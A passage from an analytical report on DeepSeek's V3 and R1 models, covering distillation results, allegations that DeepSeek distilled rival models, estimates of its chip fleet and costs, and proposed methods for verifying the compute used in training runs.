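DeepSeek tested the shortcut itself. It took six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta and trained each on the 800,000 or so examples it had used for R1, going through them two or three times with no reinforcement learning. To see whether the shortcut was necessary, it also put one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The percentages below come from the *Nature* supplement:

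| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
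| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained only by reinforcement learning on all four tests, by more than 25 points on AIME. It was also far cheaper to train. At 32 questions and 16 answers per step, 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning require the model to generate more than 5 million answers, whereas the distilled model was trained on about 800,000 existing answers. DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn by reinforcement alone and may still fall short of distilled ones.

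The distilled 32-billion-parameter model also beat V3 on all four benchmarks. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 18 trillion tokens as its larger model, the two models took almost the same pretraining compute, about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Qwen and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. Two or three passes through the distillation examples add at most 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Qwen's pretraining text. Anyone who judged the distilled model by its AIME score would wrongly conclude that it had taken far more compute than V3.

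The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is the more extreme case. It outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics but was well behind both on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. A narrow test can therefore give a very wrong estimate of a distilled model's compute, and a broad set of tests gives a better one. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a related point in a memo, ASIS International reported. He wrote that distillation could let foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He was warning about unfair competition, but his point is also a reason not to estimate compute from those benchmarks.

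None of the six models distilled from R1 matched it on any test DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's team thought further progress would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore better explains how a developer can catch up cheaply than how one can take the lead.

### The allegations against DeepSeek

In January 2025, David Sacks and OpenAI were the first to accuse DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, and neither published evidence. Amodei took no position at the time, writing that for the purposes of his essay he would take DeepSeek at its word about how it had trained its models.

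The claims became more specific in 2026. On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo, which Bloomberg reviewed, to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. Bloomberg described the memo as being about DeepSeek's attempts to train the next generation of R1, so it offers little evidence about the R1 of January 2025. However, NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models* reported that OpenAI had begun raising the issue privately soon after that model came out.

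Eleven days later, Amodei's company, Anthropic, also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the charge as one of violating corporate law, but Anthropic accused the laboratories only of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. It acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate technique when developers use it on their own models.

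VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* put DeepSeek's share of that traffic at just over 150,000 exchanges, against 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek's questions focused on reasoning and on getting around censorship. Anthropic attributed the accounts using IP addresses, payment patterns and details that pointed to particular researchers. Such evidence can show who asked the questions but not which model, if any, was trained on the answers, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's records.

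Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI policy for the America First Policy Institute, made the most direct claim about R1 itself. In written testimony to the same House committee in April 2026, he said DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He cited a paper in which he said the company described using external data to improve the model. But according to DeepSeek's published account of R1, the reasoning examples came from its own models, and human annotators checked and rewrote some of them.

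In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's team wrote that V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. However, they had noticed that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base might have picked up knowledge indirectly. They denied intentionally including such text in the "cooldown" phase, the last part of pretraining. The same passage appears in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

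This answer covers pretraining. For post-training, DeepSeek said its own V2.5, V3 and R1-series models wrote the examples, which is weaker than explicitly denying that it used anyone else's. No outsider has seen the training data for either stage.

Some of the public evidence makes the strongest version of the charge, that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from OpenAI's o1, hard to believe:

- V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September. The web pages could have contained answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but not from o1.
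- o1 showed users only its final answers, as Amodei noted, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected its chains of thought.
- Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, also before o1, and reinforcement learning still improved its mathematics. DeepSeek chose that model for this reason. The result supports the method, although 22.3% on AIME is a long way from R1's 79.8%, and DeepSeek ran the experiment itself.

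The weaker claim that DeepSeek used some answers from GPT-4o or Claude to tune its models is much more plausible, and none of these points count against it. But V3 is very unlikely to have gained its mathematical ability from GPT-4o's answers, because it scored four times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, and DeepSeek's distilled models never outscored their teacher model.

### What copied outputs would mean for the compute figures

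If the only OpenAI text V3 learned from was on the web, the reported GPU-hours already include training on it, because those pages were part of the 14.8 trillion tokens. Better data would have improved V3 somewhat without extra compute, but it would have done the same for any other model whose developer crawled the web in 2024, so it can't explain why V3 cost less than its contemporaries. It does matter in a comparison with GPT-4, which finished training three months before ChatGPT appeared, when the web held very little text of this kind. Part of the "algorithmic progress" between GPT-4 and V3 may therefore come from training on earlier models' outputs.

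If DeepSeek deliberately collected other models' outputs for post-training, its reported GPU-hours would still be right, but its cost figure would leave out the price of the data. R1's roughly 800,000 supervised examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. At illustrative prices of $10 to $60 per million tokens, that much text would cost $43,000 to $260,000, or 1% to 5% of V3's reported $5.576 million. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost less than a fifth as much if they were of similar length. They could still affect a model's abilities, since R1's own cold-start data began from only a few thousand problems.

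If R1's reasoning had been copied from another company's model, DeepSeek would have needed less reinforcement learning than it reported, so the figure of 147,000 GPU-hours would be too high, which doesn't help the sceptics. A company trying to look efficient would have no reason to inflate that number, except to hide the copying.

There is no agreed way to calculate the fuller total that the American agencies had in mind when they called the $5.6 million misleading. Counting all of GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs toward V3 would multiply its compute by seven, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 for its customers and would have used that compute anyway. Counting only the computation that produced the answers would add almost nothing, since DeepSeek needed only 5,000 GPU-hours to generate R1's own examples.

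The distillation allegation also weakens the separate charge that DeepSeek hid chips. Either secret GPUs or training on other companies' outputs would explain why V3 and R1 seemed too good for their reported compute. The more of the models' ability came from distillation, the less reason there is to suppose that DeepSeek used more compute than it reported.

The 2026 claims also weaken MiniMax's M1 as an outside check on R1's cost, because Anthropic accused MiniMax of the largest of the three campaigns. If MiniMax was already collecting answers from another company's model before it released M1 in June 2025, and used them in training, M1's low cost may also depend partly on that model.

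## DeepSeek's chips, experiments and total spending

People who suspect that DeepSeek used more computing to train V3 than it reported usually point to the number of chips it owned. DeepSeek has never published that number, and most of the figures in circulation, including one that members of Congress have used, come from SemiAnalysis.

### The SemiAnalysis estimate

On 31 January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, roughly 10,000 of them H800s and 10,000 H100s. That leaves about 30,000 H20s, and they said DeepSeek had ordered many more. Adding the 10,000 older A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021 brings the total to 60,000, the count that heise gave:

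| Chip | Estimated number | Could a Chinese company buy it lawfully? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |

DeepSeek and High-Flyer share these chips across several locations and use them for trading, research, training and answering users' questions. Patel and colleagues estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them costs $944 million, but don't say how many years of operation the second figure covers.

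They disclosed little about how they reached these numbers. They introduced the chip counts with "we believe", referred readers to the Accelerator Model, a product SemiAnalysis sells, for detail, and credited a chart jointly to Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI chips and export controls. They cited no invoices, shipping records or witnesses. They noted that DeepSeek had advertised jobs with access to tens of thousands of GPUs and no usage limits. That evidence comes from the company itself, but it fits 20,000 chips as well as 60,000.

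The dollar figures are not independent evidence for the chip counts. Dividing $1.6 billion by 60,000 gives about $26,700 per chip, including its share of the server, so SemiAnalysis probably multiplied its chip count by typical prices. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. If the count is wrong, both totals are wrong too. The security news site CyberScoop, describing a congressional report, wrote that High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek. This smaller sum can be consistent with the larger totals, because High-Flyer may own many of the servers itself.

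### How 50,000 Hopper chips became 50,000 H100s

Alexandr Wang and Amodei both said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The claim probably began as a misreading of Dylan Patel's earlier figure for all Hopper chips. Amodei corrected himself in a footnote published on 29 January, explaining that he had assumed the reports meant the H100 because it is by far the best-known Hopper chip. Two days later, Patel and colleagues wrote that 50,000 Hopper GPUs were "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed".

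Amodei thought the correction "doesn't change the situation much". That is fair for his main point, that DeepSeek had far more money and chips than the $6 million suggested. But the correction matters a good deal for the charge of hiding chips, because it cuts from 50,000 to 10,000 the number of H100s that DeepSeek would have had to get illegally. Amodei himself relied on the corrected mix elsewhere in the essay when he argued that the export controls must be working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have a full fleet of H100s.

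Smuggling 10,000 chips is plausible. They would cost about $270 million at SemiAnalysis's implied price, and Amodei wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, though $100 billion cannot. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reports that the US Department of Justice broke up an operation that had smuggled more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s into China, or about 6,000 chips at the same price. Its account of the case does not connect those chips to DeepSeek.

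### What American officials have said

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published an investigation of DeepSeek. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), repeated reports that more than 60,000 Nvidia chips had gone into developing DeepSeek, and suggested that the company might have got them by evading export controls. According to Claims Journal (2025), the lawmakers took the number from SemiAnalysis, so it is not a second estimate. SemiAnalysis had written about chips that DeepSeek could use for all its work, but a reader of the press release could easily think that 60,000 chips had trained its models.

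Two months later a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. The official also said that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was seeking remote access to data centres there (Taipei Times, 2025). The official gave no number and declined to say whether the evasion had succeeded. "Access" could include chips that DeepSeek rents abroad and never brings into China.

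Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s, but far fewer than 50,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that answer, and its sales records would not necessarily show chips resold on the grey market. The unnamed sources and SemiAnalysis agree that DeepSeek had some H100s, which is probably the best reading of the evidence, but none of them said that DeepSeek had trained V3 on those chips.

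In September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, which it had used for R1's pilot experiments. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* also mentioned the October 2022 ban on selling A100s to China. But if High-Flyer bought them in 2021, as SemiAnalysis wrote, the purchase was legal. The disclosure supports SemiAnalysis's inclusion of A100s in its breakdown, but not its figure for how many there were. It also shows that DeepSeek's earlier papers had not listed all the kinds of chip it owned.

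On 28 January 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. His letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes how Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek make training more efficient, and quotes a statement in an internal Nvidia report that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same sentence appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's technical report. Nvidia's staff may have copied it, so the quote may not be independent confirmation. The documents cover 2024, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, and V3 came out in the last week of that year.

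Moolenaar did not dispute the 2.788 million GPU-hours and used the figure to argue that Nvidia's help had let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of weaker chips. The committee has therefore cited both the large fleet and the small training run, and the two are compatible.

### Blackwell chips and later models

Since late 2025 most of the allegations have concerned Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, which the United States has not allowed Nvidia to sell to China. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to train its next model. PhoneArena put the number at 2,000 to 2,300. Buyers had supposedly ordered the chips for "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, then taken the equipment apart and shipped it to China labelled as something else. The Decoder reported that the operation relied on eight-chip servers because they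 are easier to move. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "far-fetched". PhoneArena reported that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that the official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American hardware and, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*, to claim publicly that it had used Huawei chips. That makes the accusation hard to test, because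 a model with no trace of Blackwell chips would also fit it.

Some routes to newer chips were or may have been lawful. Reuters' *AI Innovator DeepSeek Added to China's List for Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026) reported that Beijing had approved DeepSeek's purchase of H200s, a faster Hopper chip that Washington had agreed to let Chinese companies buy, though Beijing was still settling the conditions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, described officials' worry that Chinese companies had used a gap in the rules to acquire Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. That worry was about Chinese companies in general.

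The first claim based on the models themselves came in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reported that UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, had developed a "fingerprinting" technique to identify which GPUs trained a downloadable model. The group linked Blackwell chips to DeepSeek V4 and to models from three other Chinese developers. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) covered the finding two days later. Even if the technique is sound, it identifies the type of chip but not its location, so it can't distinguish smuggled Blackwells from ones rented abroad.

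None of this concerns the V3 released in December 2024. It makes DeepSeek's general statements about its hardware less trustworthy, but V3's reported GPU-hours could be accurate even if DeepSeek's statement about V4's chips was false. Fingerprinting would probably not show whether V3 was trained on H800s or H100s, because the two chips belong to the same generation and do arithmetic at the same speed.

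### How much of the fleet V3 needed

Suppose SemiAnalysis was right about the 50,000 Hopper chips. Running all of them for a year gives 50,000 × 8,760 hours, or 438 million GPU-hours. V3's reported 2.788 million GPU-hours are 0.6% of that. Many of the 50,000 are H20s, which are poor at training, so it is worth repeating the sum for smaller fleets:

| Chips counted | GPU-hours in a year | V3's share | Days to match V3's GPU-hours |
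|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek's reported cluster) | 17.9 million | 15.5% | 57 |
| 10,000 H800s | 87.6 million | 3.2% | 12 |
| 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s | 175 million | 1.6% | 6 |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | 438 million | 0.6% | 2.3 |

Every fleet in the table could have trained V3 and had capacity left over. Even the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed would have been free for about 84% of the year. Amodei pointed out that American laboratories own many more chips than they use to train their headline models. They use the rest for research, for larger models that aren't ready, and for runs that need more than one attempt. So the estimate of DeepSeek's fleet cannot refute its claim about V3's training cost.

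The larger fleet does not confirm the claim either. It weakens one of the checks on V3's token count, because training on three times the reported text in two months would have taken about 6,100 chips, and DeepSeek had enough if it had 10,000 H800s. It would still have needed to connect 6,100 of them in one place, and Patel and colleagues wrote that the chips were spread over several sites. The larger fleet makes a hidden, longer run possible, but it is not evidence that one took place.

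The argument from motive has a similar gap, because a company hiding smuggled H100s could write "H800" in the paper without changing the number of hours.

### From the final run to the whole company

Much of the dispute over whether $5.576 million was "the real cost" came from people answering different questions. The cost of V3 can mean at least five things:

| What is counted | Best available figure | Where it comes from |
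|---|---|---|
| V3's final run, at a rental price | $5.576 million | DeepSeek |
| The same plus R1's training | $5.87 million | DeepSeek |
| Experiments and abandoned runs as well | Not disclosed | |
| Staff | Not disclosed; about 150 employees | SemiAnalysis |
| All the hardware the company uses | $1.6 billion for servers, $944 million to operate them | SemiAnalysis |

DeepSeek said that its figure left out the experiments. Patel and colleagues mentioned reports of salaries above $1.3 million for promising candidates. Few employees are likely to earn that much, but at an average of $200,000, chosen only for illustration, 150 people would cost $30 million a year, more than five times the cost of the final training run.

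Dividing research costs between models is partly arbitrary. Patel and colleagues wrote that a team spent several months developing V3's attention method. DeepSeek first used the method in V2, and every later model that uses it benefits, so any estimate of V3's full cost depends on how much of that work the estimator assigns to V3.

The rows of the table also can't simply be added. A rental price already includes a share of what the chip cost to buy, house and power, because the company renting it out has to recover those costs. Adding $1.6 billion of servers to a $5.576 million rental bill would therefore count the same hardware twice. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* treated the larger sum as a correction of the smaller, but the smaller sum is the price of using some of the chips for two months, not of owning all of them.

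SemiAnalysis's own figures suggest that the run may have cost DeepSeek less than it reported. If the $944 million covers four years of operation, the servers and their operation cost about $2.5 billion in total. For 60,000 chips running around the clock for four years, that is $1.21 per GPU-hour, and V3's run would have cost $3.4 million. An H800 probably costs more per hour than this average, since the fleet also includes older A100s and less powerful H20s. But $1.21 is close to the $1.17 that SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives as the hourly cost of an H100 in July 2026 to a large cloud company that owns it.

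Market rents give a range on the other side. Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H100 in 2024 and treats $2 as the general industry price, the same one DeepSeek chose. Here is what DeepSeek's GPU-hours cost at each price:

| Price per GPU-hour | V3 (2.788 million GPU-hours) | V3 and R1 (2.935 million GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.17 | $3.3 million | $3.4 million |
| $1.50 | $4.2 million | $4.4 million |
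| $2.00 | $5.6 million | $5.9 million |
| $3.00 | $8.4 million | $8.8 million |

No believable price changes the picture. For V3's final run to cost $100 million, an H800 would have to rent for $36 an hour.

At SemiAnalysis's implied price of $26,700 per chip, a new company would need about $55 million to buy 2,048 H800s with their servers before training anything. That is about ten times the reported cost of the training run. The company could also use the chips for other work for years, but one without the money could not start unless it rented a cluster of that size.

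### The share of a budget that final runs take

Experiments are the largest unknown in DeepSeek's costs, but other companies' spending gives some idea of their size. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI split its computing spending in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It combined this with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two, to get about $5 billion for research and development.

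Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. Those ranges, combined with a range of rental prices, put the run's cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion research and development total. That total is also uncertain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and so includes projections for the last three months of the year.

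Two Chinese companies later provided better data. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research computing when they sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those sums with estimates of what the companies' released models had cost to train:

| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
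|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

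If DeepSeek resembled these companies, the V3 and R1 runs, at $5.87 million, would imply total research and development computing costs of $26 million to $61 million. That is several times the headline figure and about 1% of what OpenAI spent. The true number is probably higher, because the sum should also include the final runs of other models DeepSeek released in 2024, such as V2. In GPU-hours, the range is 13 million to 31 million, which the disclosed cluster of 2,048 chips would have taken nine to 20 months to supply. A normal amount of experimenting could therefore easily have required more chips than DeepSeek described in its V3 report, though it would not have required anywhere near 50,000.

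A sceptic could also use this ratio to argue that V3 took much more computing than DeepSeek reported, and this argument is stronger than one based on the chip count alone. If DeepSeek had 438 million GPU-hours a year and put a tenth of them into final runs, as OpenAI did, those runs should have used about 44 million, 16 times V3's reported total.

The ratio compares two amounts of spending, but the 438 million GPU-hours measure capacity. OpenAI and MiniMax rent their chips, and Z.ai mostly does, so their bills reflect computing they paid for to do research. DeepSeek runs its own data centres, and its 438 million GPU-hours include idle time, High-Flyer's trading, answers to users, and the hours of many H20s that SemiAnalysis did not say had all arrived by the start of 2024. Counting only the 10,000 H800s, the same tenth comes to about 9 million GPU-hours, three times V3's run. Some of that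 gap would be V2 and the other models DeepSeek released that year, and the difference between OpenAI's share and MiniMax's could more than explain the rest. The ratio therefore gives no good reason to think that V3's figure is too low.

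## Records that would verify a compute claim

The outside checks on V3 do not establish how many tokens it was trained on or how much computing power DeepSeek used on runs it discarded. DeepSeek's own computers should have recorded both. An outsider who could see those records and confirm they were genuine would not need to infer either figure from benchmark scores or chip counts.

### The records a training run leaves

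A run the size of V3's normally produces four kinds of record. DeepSeek has published a summary or an end product of each:

| Record | What it contains | What it would settle | What DeepSeek has made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Copies of the model's parameters, saved at intervals | How much text went into the model | The finished models |
| Training log | The prediction error and duration of every step | The number of steps and any restarts | A statement that the run never went back to an earlier saved state |
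| Data record | The training text in order, or a hash of each piece | The token count and any text from other models | The total, 14.8 trillion tokens, and a general description |
| Cluster usage records | Which job ran on which chips, and when | GPU-hours, experiments and abandoned runs | GPU-hours for each stage of V3 and R1 |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the code. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, so a company can publish hashes of its data without revealing the data.

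The training log would be the quickest check on the token count. V3's reported token count corresponds to about 235,000 training steps, and twice as many tokens would have taken 470,000. But DeepSeek could edit the log, so it would be better evidence if it matched other records, such as the checkpoints and the cluster's job history.

Usage records could also show whether DeepSeek measured its 2,664,000 GPU-hours or calculated them, and they are the only direct evidence about abandoned runs. An outside auditor's main job would be to check that the records are complete. An auditor who knew which chips DeepSeek owned could find out what each was doing throughout 2024 and look for hours that no listed job explains.

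### What DeepSeek has disclosed

In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored how much DeepSeek discloses in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, with one point for each item. DeepSeek earned 5 of 20 points for its training data and 4 of 9 for computing and its environmental effects. It received credit for disclosing the size of its data, how long training took, the number and type of chips, its use of its own cluster and how GPU-hours were split between stages.

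DeepSeek scored zero for the FLOPs in its final run, because it reported GPU-hours instead. That gap matters little, since anyone can do the conversion. Three other zeros bear directly on the open quantities:

- DeepSeek doesn't disclose the computing it used for experiments.
- It names no independent organisation that has had access to its training data.
- It doesn't describe the data well enough for anyone to assemble the same collection.

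The available descriptions of the training data give little detail. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, but a general policy page also mentions data licensed from other companies. Stanford CRFM could not tell whether DeepSeek collected the web pages itself or took them from existing public datasets. If DeepSeek had named its sources, outsiders could at least have estimated whether they would yield 14.8 trillion tokens after filtering.

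Stanford's scores measure disclosure, not accuracy. DeepSeek received its point for data size by publishing a figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, and it would have received the same point for a false figure.

A little more information came out when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* along with its review file. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers' comments by clarifying technical details and toning down language that made the model sound human. The company also posted samples of its reinforcement-learning questions and supervised data. These samples show what kind of data DeepSeek used, but not how much.

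An AI governance researcher published a critique of the R1 paper that questioned its cost claims and the review process (*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*). The critique recommended mandatory, structured documentation of training data and independent audits.

### Re-running part of the training

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early method for checking a training run without trusting the developer's paperwork. The developer saves checkpoints and hashes its data, and a verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. Checking more intervals gives more assurance but takes more compute.

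Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built this idea into a system that governments could use to enforce rules on large training runs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then designed and tested a set of checks. They work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every piece of training text, adds a random number and hashes the result. This produces a seed, a number that fixes both the model's random starting parameters and the order of the text.
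2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals, as large runs usually do anyway.
3. The developer gives the verifier a transcript consisting of the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recalculates the seed from the data and confirms that the starting parameters and the order of the text follow from it.
5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every interval between checkpoints.
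6. For a few intervals, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed text and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The two results in step 6 never match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. The verifier therefore measures the distance between the two sets of parameters and divides it by the average distance they moved during the interval. The interval passes if the ratio is small enough.

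The low-compute tests in step 5 rely on a model briefly memorizing the text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization as the model's average error on text it hasn't trained on minus its error on the text in question. The difference is largest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, then shrinks. A checkpoint that shows no such memorization probably didn't come from training on the listed data.

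They tested this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on public checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for a model as large as V3, but it weakened near the end of training.

The cost would be modest for V3. When they sample 1% of the text, the cheap tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training, which for V3's pretraining would be 35,000 GPU-hours, or $69,000 at DeepSeek's price. Re-running 1,000 steps would take another 11,300 GPU-hours, or about $23,000, and finish in under six hours on 2,048 H800s. The verifier would need access to a similar cluster, which Choi and colleagues list among the method's expensive requirements.

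The developer would also have to reveal its data and parameters. Shavit proposed running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would hand over only hashes of its files in advance, then load the files themselves once the checks began.

### How a developer could cheat

Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens and wanted to pass off half of them as the whole. It could have tried four things:

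- **Mix the extra text in evenly.** The memory tests would miss this, because the verifier can't test text it doesn't know about. Re-running an interval would catch it, because training on only the listed text would lead to different parameters. In the GPT-2 experiments, re-running exposed an interval with 50% extra text of the same kind, and one with just 5% extra text of a different kind.
- **Report the second half only.** DeepSeek could have presented the half-trained model as its starting point, but the seed in step 1 rules this out by fixing the starting parameters.
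- **Splice two runs together.** The parameters would jump at the join, and later checkpoints would show no memory of the text before it. Inserting averaged checkpoints to smooth the jump also fails, because they never trained on the listed text.
- **Forge the text.** A developer can construct or reorder text so that training pushes the parameters towards a chosen result. The seed makes this very hard, because changing any of the text changes the order of all of it.

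The number of re-runs needed depends on how widely the extra text is spread. If it affects a share q of the intervals, n random re-runs will find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Text spread through the whole run would show up in the first re-run. Text confined to a tenth of the intervals would take 22 re-runs for a 90% chance of detection, although concentrating it that much would also make the parameters move suspiciously far.

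Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses modest additions to a few intervals. A developer might also disguise a large change in the parameters by using smaller training adjustments than it reported. They call their tests a first proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure. But an understatement large enough to change the debate about V3 would be among the easier ones to detect.

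Re-running a few intervals of V3's training from saved checkpoints would be a weaker test if DeepSeek released its records now. The company trained V3 without publicly committing to a seed, so a verifier couldn't rule out a forged starting point, and a forger would have had nearly two years to prepare. If DeepSeek kept its checkpoints, this test would still be far better evidence than anything available today.

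R1 is harder to check because the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the training text doesn't exist until the model writes it. A transcript also records only what a model learned from, so it would leave out the time chips sat idle, which accounts for most of R1-Zero's reported 101,000 GPU-hours. Only the cluster's usage records could confirm that figure.

### Finding the runs that a developer leaves out

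Even a perfect transcript of V3's final run would not show a failed attempt before it. Shavit proposed finding unreported runs by inspecting the chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a matching transcript for every hash. Refusing would count against the developer, as it would in a financial audit.

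An abandoned attempt at V3 would leave hashes, just like the successful run. At the illustrative rate of one copy per chip every ten days, a month of abandoned training on 2,048 chips would leave about 6,000 hashes.

Shavit also gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect. He assumes one copy every ten days, chips as fast as an H100 and a run spread over a year. With those assumptions and estimates of DeepSeek's fleet, a 90% chance of catching a hidden run with twice V3's reported compute would require about 230 inspections a year for 10,000 chips, or 1,160 for 50,000. Both are about 2.3% of the fleet.

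None of this was in place in 2024, and DeepSeek would be a difficult case even for a working system:

- Many chips already sold lack the security features that the logging needs, and governments may not be able to add them afterwards.
- Inspectors need a list of every chip the developer owns. For DeepSeek, that list is one of the things in dispute.
- Chips that do other kinds of work, such as High-Flyer's trading, may have to be exempt.

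### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Openly released models lose some exemptions above the threshold. V3 came out before these duties began to apply in August 2025. Its reported 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs are a third of the threshold, so the true figure would have to be about three times higher for V3 to reach it.

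The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe two ways to estimate training compute. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation. Or it can use the model's architecture to count the operations needed for each token, as outsiders did for V3. Providers may use another method, but they must judge their estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

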